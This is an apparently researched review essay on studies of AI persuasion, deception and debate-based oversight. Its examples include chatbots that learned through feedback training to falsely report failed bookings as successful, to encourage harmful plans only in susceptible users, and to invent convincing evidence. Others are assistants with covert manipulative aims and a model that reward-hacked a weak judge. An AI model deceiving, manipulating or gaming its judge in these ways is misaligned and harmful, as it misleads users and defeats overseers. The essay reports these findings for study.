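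*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers in a simulated online market under three kinds of pressure: higher platform fees, a price war with other sellers, and debt. When the market relied on reputation alone, their deception scores averaged between 7.4 and 9.8, with margins of about 6, so pressure from rivals was no worse than the other kinds. But in markets that also used warrants, a form of seller's guarantee meant to discourage deception, the price war raised deception to about the level of markets without warrants. This is more direct evidence that rivalry does harm than anything in *Moloch's Bargain*, because the price war weakened a protection that customers would otherwise have had.

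In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bidding against each other for business deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive raised the density of GPT-5's deceptions from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve its win rate. A moderate amount of deception worked better than the maximum, which resembles the finding that people like flattery only up to a point.

### Learning whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, produced much more extreme behaviour than *Moloch's Bargain*. The researchers trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs up and thumbs down, the kind of signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training the following spring. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got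 a thumbs down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and rewarded it for taking their side. It learned to encourage them. Both changes took only a few rounds, although Williams and colleagues started from a version of Llama with ordinary safety training. Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, also learned such behaviour.

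Real people seeking therapy would often reward honest advice, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans of the 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice. It learned this even when the background text didn't say who was gullible.

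A hypothetical example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98 out of 100 users rate sensible advice at 0.9 and harmful encouragement at 0.1, and the other two give the opposite ratings.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.884 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Each user gets what she rates highly | 0.900 |

The third chatbot scores only 0.016 higher than the first, but if training can find this improvement, it will move the model towards the third chatbot's behavior. A company that looked at average satisfaction would see a slightly better product.

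Standard tests wouldn't detect the harmful behaviour either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. The AI therapist's reputation wouldn't reveal the problem, because 98% of customers could truthfully recommend it and the other 2% would also be pleased with it, at least at first.

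When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful replies as for the user's own good. They think training had distorted its reasoning to fit whatever earned approval, though they caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

The experiment's main weakness is that all the approval came from another language model. The researchers call one of their settings unrealistic, because users who took up a harmful habit on the chatbot's advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful replies, and the 2% experiment makes this more plausible. But nobody knows how reliably a model could identify those users in ordinary conversation, where the cues are much less obvious. The experiment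 also had no competing chatbots, so it too is evidence about optimisation rather than competition.

### Approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used real people to judge the results. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to earn high predicted ratings.

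For one task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers. They did this twice, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the other task, programming, they rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with similarly simple tests.

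They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the answers, with a bonus for correct judgements. The judges had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
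| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more often correct. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and no longer contradicted themselves when defending a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The judges put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and trained models, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs.

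Wen and colleagues presented this as a natural result of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had co-led the experiment on user feedback, and all three accept that training a model on users' approval can teach it to mislead those users. They object to the set-up Wen and colleagues used.

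An examination of the training code found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage. Since neither the model being trained nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, training could reward only how the argument sounded. The reproduced models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, training also truncated about a third of the problems.

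Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the Arena reward model, a newer version of Llama and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but it may not explain all of the original result.

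According to the critics, the original researchers replied that truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned either one. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges, so those judges may still have been misled. But they have removed most of the reason to think that ordinary RLHF would mislead judges too.

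Together, the two versions of the experiment support a narrower conclusion: training on approval taught the model to give correct answers when it and its judge could both see the passage, and convincing answers when neither could see enough of it. Someone who asks an AI adviser about an investment or a diagnosis is often closer to the second situation.

### Remedies tried in training

When Wen and colleagues trained their models on actual correctness, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. But this training only works where someone knows the correct answer, which isn't the case for most advice about a person's life.

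Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to stop the therapy chatbot's harmful encouragement, even when such examples made up to 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer could mistake it for a solution.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four variants they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned instead to talk users out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising. Users would eventually notice a missing ticket, but they may never discover that the chatbot discouraged them from travelling because its booking tool had failed.

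El and Zou suggest using their probes similarly, to suppress misbehaviour during training, but warn that no set of probes can cover everything. The booking result shows how a model might get past them. For instance, a probe that looked only for invented numbers would miss an invented material.

The chatbots in *RLHS* (2025) advise customers on what to buy. Ordinary training would rate them by the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, but RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) simulates the purchase and its outcome before collecting a rating. A customer who had liked hearing that her watch case was silicone would give a lower rating after unpacking a plastic one. Another language model can play the customer, so a developer doesn't have to wait months for real outcomes. However, the method depends on the quality of the simulation. Without information about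 what the case is made of, a simulator can't reproduce the customer's disappointment, and the outcome of a purchase is much easier to simulate than that of a quarrel or a career change.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models only to persuade. These models also misbehaved without being told to, and the researchers report that safeguards reduced the misbehaviour.

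## Measurements of how well current models persuade

Language models played the audience in most of those training experiments. Other researchers have tested AI persuaders on tens of thousands of real people, and found that a conversation of about ten minutes can shift political opinions and raise money for charity. They know much less about whether an AI that persuades someone also gains that person's lasting favour.

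A typical experiment asks people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talk to an AI that argues for the statement, and answer the question again. A control group answers without hearing the argument, because answers can change for other reasons. If people who talked to the AI end up at 62 on average and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 points, but that could mean everyone moved a little or a few people moved a lot. Changing a survey answer has no consequences for the participant, so some experiments also offer a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition or give away part of a bonus.

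### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this method with 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. People could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

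The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then compared the models and varied how they trained and instructed them.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's original training | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Choosing the reply most likely to persuade, open models | +2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | +0.63 |
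| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 |

Larger models persuaded people better when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, whose makers train them in different ways, size made no reliable difference. The March version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger.

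The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them must come from OpenAI's later training. The newer version dates from 27 March 2025. By Altman's account, OpenAI's updates were already making ChatGPT too agreeable by then. OpenAI hasn't published the details of the training, so we don't know whether the same training made the model both more agreeable and more persuasive.

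At each turn, the researchers had the model write at least 12 candidate replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Small competitors could therefore build a persuasive model without having a leading one.

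Personalisation mattered less than many people fear. None of the three methods the researchers tried added more than a point. But the models were given only a person's opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as her age and party. A chatbot with access to a year of someone's conversations has far more information, and the experiment can't show how persuasive it would be.

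### Against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The study connected each participant with either a human or an AI, without revealing which, to discuss one of ten British policies by text. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

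The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the policies, were each paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
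| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. No individual human did reliably better than the AI average.

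For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, though it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

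The rules may have favoured the AI, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer. A canvasser may also do better in person, and a friend or family doctor may persuade someone in ways that a stranger can't.

### More claims and more false ones

In the 2025 study, the models persuaded people most when they made the most factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so a conversation with 25 claims would be expected to move someone 4.5 points more than one with ten. Some techniques that people often consider powerful, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be persuasive.

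The contest with the experts showed the same pattern. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with people weighing reasons. The third is closer to manipulation, because many weak arguments would work too.

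Many of the claims were false, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower for this version than for the August 2024 one. Choosing the most persuasive reply lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 percentage points.

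The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. The listener therefore hears about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five, so she may learn more facts and also come to believe more falsehoods.

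The false claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After they accounted for the total number of claims, the number of false ones didn't predict persuasion either. Models may make false claims because they run out of facts they know when they try to produce 25 in a few minutes.

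This should mean that a company gains nothing by having its model lie, but it may also gain nothing by having the model check its facts, because listeners rarely notice when claims are false. In the contest with the experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought it had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If checking slows a model down or makes it say less, a competitor that doesn't check would have the advantage, unless someone else checks what both of them say.

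### Changing minds and getting people to act

A company that wants customers needs people to act, and an AI that is good at changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

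The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of the eight strategies the researchers tried in the second experiment, giving information about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was close to zero in both experiments, but with only 15 versions in one and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link.

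Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This may be part of the explanation, since people who already agree with a petition don't need many facts about it but may need a push to sign.

The contest with the canvassers also measured real donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, described what a donation could achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. However, £1 is a small sum, and it came from the researchers.

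### Assistants with hidden aims

The persuaders in these studies argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested assistants that pretended to help. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unneeded product or blaming oneself for a quarrel.

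Participants rated options, discussed them with an assistant and rated them again. One assistant tried to benefit the user. Another secretly aimed to steer the user towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, money | Moved to a harmful option, emotional | Found it helpful, money | Found it helpful, emotional |
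|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The first two figures for money come from the results section. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% instead, but the gap is large in both. Participants could not lose real money, and people may be more careful when they can.

The tactics did no additional harm, but they made the assistant seem less helpful. In the money decisions, 28.9% of participants mentioned, unprompted, signs of a hidden motive in the assistant that used the tactics, compared with 13.2% for the assistant that had only the hidden aim. A company that wanted to steer people would therefore do better without the tactics. As with flattery, people seem to react worse to obvious manipulation than to subtle manipulation.

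Helpfulness ratings would give the neutral assistant some advantage over its manipulative rivals in the financial decisions. In the emotional decisions, people rated the assistant with only a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the neutral one, so a market that relied on these ratings would give neither much advantage over the other.

Google DeepMind has run larger studies of this kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a covert goal of moving people towards one side of a public policy issue, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in one version and not to deceive anyone in another. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

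Afterwards, participants could spend some of their bonus on what they had chosen, for example by investing it or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. They learned only later that the funds and supplements were invented.

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it changed more people's minds than the cards did and got more of them to invest their bonus. It also beat the cards on public policy, but didn't make people significantly more likely to donate. It was least effective in health, where it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference when it wasn't instructed to manipulate. People found it repetitive there, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. Because the cards were biased too, the study doesn't show how far people moved from where balanced advice would have left them.

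In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet in most comparisons it was about equally effective either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, possibly because the model used them on people who were already resisting. Counting manipulative phrases in a model's replies is therefore a poor way to estimate how much it influences people.

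### What AI companies watch for

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level. They have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs on the list.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included persuasion, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with it through its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

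The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of capabilities to research further. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. Another AI safety researcher told the magazine that handling the risk through terms of service seemed reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as helping someone make a chemical weapon.

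By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. The company used early results from the Gemini studies in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March, and it remains in the current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

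OpenAI still covers the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The remaining disagreement may be partly about which document should cover the risk.

Google's definition is aimed at people who misuse a model on a large scale. It fits a propagandist better than a company that makes its own chatbot a little more persuasive to keep its subscribers. The second case matters most for competition, and a company could do this for years without crossing a threshold meant for large-scale misuse.

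### Paid listeners and fading effects

The best reason to doubt that these results matter much outside the laboratory is that researchers paid the participants. Someone at home can close the window when a chatbot starts arguing about immigration. Hackenburg and colleagues think getting people to sit through long, fact-filled conversations may be the main obstacle to AI persuasion. Their participants did stay for five more exchanges than they had to, but they had all signed up for a paid study.

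The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 participants from the contest with the experts, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share than the control group.

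These experiments had only one persuader at a time, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain after people heard from the other side, as they do in ordinary life. A voter who has just talked to one party's chatbot may talk to the other party's chatbot the next day, or to her sister.

A popular AI assistant has less difficulty getting people's attention than a political campaign does, though. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being paid, often for advice. An effect that fades in a few months may not need to last longer if the person comes back the next day. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or strengthen it.

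### Persuading people and keeping them

Changing someone's opinion, even permanently, is different from winning the favour for which AI systems compete. A person may support a new tax because a chatbot persuaded them to, yet never use that chatbot again, and the donations went to Save the Children rather than to Anthropic. An AI could also lose favour if people later regret what it talked them into. Sabour and colleagues told their participants about the hidden aims after the experiment. It would have been useful to know how many would still have used the same assistant, and whether they would have trusted the next one.

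Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on several of these studies. The Institute's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen) divides AI influence into persuasion, deception (deliberately misinforming people) and relationship-seeking (encouraging people to treat the AI as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions). A system can combine them, for instance by using the trust it has built to make its arguments more convincing.

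To study deception, the institute had 16,000 people play games in which they had a reason to keep a secret if they were talking to an AI. The AI systems were better than humans at getting them to reveal the secret. But relationship-seeking is the closest of the three to lasting favour, because it gives people a reason to come back whether or not the advice was good.

In one trial, 3,500 people used AI systems for a month. The researchers adjusted the models internally so that some sought a relationship with the user more than others did. People became most attached to the models that sought one moderately, much as they seem to like a moderate amount of flattery best. Over the month, they wanted to talk to the AI more but enjoyed it less, and a business counting return visits would miss that drop in enjoyment. The emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time, but Gausen reports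 that they brought no long-term psychological or social benefit.

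## Two AIs arguing before one judge

In most of the persuasion experiments, each participant heard from one persuader, and nobody pointed out its false claims. AI safety researchers have studied debate, in which two AIs defend opposing answers to a question and attack each other's arguments in front of a judge. People who judge debates have generally chosen the correct answer more often than people who question a single AI that may be arguing for the wrong one. But chatbots competing in the market don't have to answer each other's arguments, as AIs in a debate do.

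### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AIs each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the AI's answer without watching a debate.

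The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, somebody asks where to go on holiday, and one AI says Alaska while the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare the two places in full, because each AI has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case most.

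Debate can also settle questions that the judge could never work out alone. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose an AI claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are really 172. It has to say how many are in each half of the range, and if its two figures add up to 173, at least one of them is false. Its opponent points to a half with a false figure, and the AI has to divide that half again. After ten rounds only one number is left, perhaps 1,001, and the AI has to insist that it is prime. The judge only needs to check some addition and whether this last number is prime, which it isn't, because it equals 7 × 11 × 13. Settling a dispute over the number of primes up to a million would take 20 rounds.

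They prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the judge could only settle problems whose answers are quick to check. However, the judge in the proof is an algorithm that makes no mistakes, so the theorem doesn't cover a judge who is swayed by one debater's manner.

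It also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a problem that earlier researchers had identified, called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument so long and tangled that the honest one can't rebut it briefly.

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image-recognition program, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When one AI chose pixels to support the true digit and another chose pixels to support a false one, the judge picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. This result depended on barring both AIs from lying about pixels and making the dishonest one commit to a false digit at the start. Without that commitment, the judge picked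 the true digit only 74.4% of the time.

### A story the judge can't read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only a question about the story and two possible answers, and each copy argued for one answer over three rounds. A program marked the quotations that really appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those.

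For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had introduced this comparison in a study with human debaters.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on such questions, so judges who watched a debate did almost as well as those readers.

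Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive. Each AI wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. A company makes the same kind of selection when it keeps the chatbot version that users like best. With a single adviser, picking arguments this way made AI judges less accurate, because it helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. In debates, where an opponent could reply, it made judges more accurate, because it helped the side with the right answer more.

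The marked quotations were important to this result. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when debates contained only arguments, and better when they contained only quotations. Without a way to check quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

Debate helped less on other kinds of questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including maths, logic and science. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage. Even on the hidden-text tasks, judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

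An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. In another version of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues had the adviser argue for the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task. The judges believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

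Whether adding a rival helps users overall depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In an invented example where each question has two possible answers, users accept 95% of a lone adviser's answers, whether right or wrong. If a rival criticises every answer, they accept 85% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

| Adviser is right | Users end up right without criticism | Users end up right with criticism |
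|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 67.5% |
| 82% of the time | 79% | 79% |
| 90% of the time | 86% | 81.5% |

So a rival's criticism can make a good adviser's users less accurate on average. The criticism may still be worth having if acting on a wrong answer does much more harm than doubting a right one, as with advice about a dangerous drug.

### Judges with opinions of their own

People rarely judge controversial questions neutrally. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. The judges either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate a claim or questioned a single copy that argued for a randomly chosen side.

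In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and took little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after each kind of session.

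| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Scientific developments | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser did the most damage when it argued against a judge who was right. Judges kept the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions. Debate had a clear advantage over the single adviser for judges with mainstream views, but for sceptics the advantage could have been due to chance.

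The other study found a larger improvement, but its judges still did only somewhat better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Among AI judges, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of a small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of three copies of one model, an outnumbered judge gave up its answer 25.8% of the time when that answer was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. An AI agent that picks advisers for a user might therefore do better if it consulted models from several companies.

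### When style beats evidence

Debaters can also win through rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story, with a bonus for naming the real culprit. Both debaters had the same evidence and were not allowed to make up facts. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: planting an early impression, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or writing at greater length. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent.

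The margin of error runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and none of the four techniques had a clear effect by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges and put off none, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. The longer arguments also included an extra reason, which might have persuaded people on its merits. Only one side in each debate used a technique. If both did, the effects might cancel out, as they do in the invented contest between service and charm, where all the rivals end up equally charming.

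An honest AI that refuses to use such techniques is in a harder position. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) sets up such a contest before an AI judge. One AI explains the correct answer neutrally, and the other defends a falsehood emotionally and without admitting doubt. Neither can reply to the other, so the judge must notice the falsehood unaided. People may not be good at this either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a lone persuader did better with true claims than false ones only if the listener was already confident about the answer.

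### Training against a critic

Experiments that train models to win approval rarely compare training with and without a rival. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve hard maths problems, using rewards from a weaker AI judge that didn't know the answers.

Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the version with a critic, the same model in a different role attacked each solution, and the solver and critic divided the reward. If the judge accepted a solution in six of its eight verdicts, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the correct answers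 themselves reached 77.3%.

Here, training a model for a judge's approval was less harmful when the model had a rival critic. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to at most 150 words solved this, but also kept the critic from explaining difficult points fully.

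More capable AIs may be harder to oversee by debate or any similar method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research that compared debate with three other forms of oversight. Debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the AI being overseen grew stronger.

### What a product could borrow from debate

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge with a single adviser. Consulting another company's chatbot adds a second adviser, but the two don't respond to each other.

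Just seeing an alternative answer doesn't seem to help much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two candidate answers to a question adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

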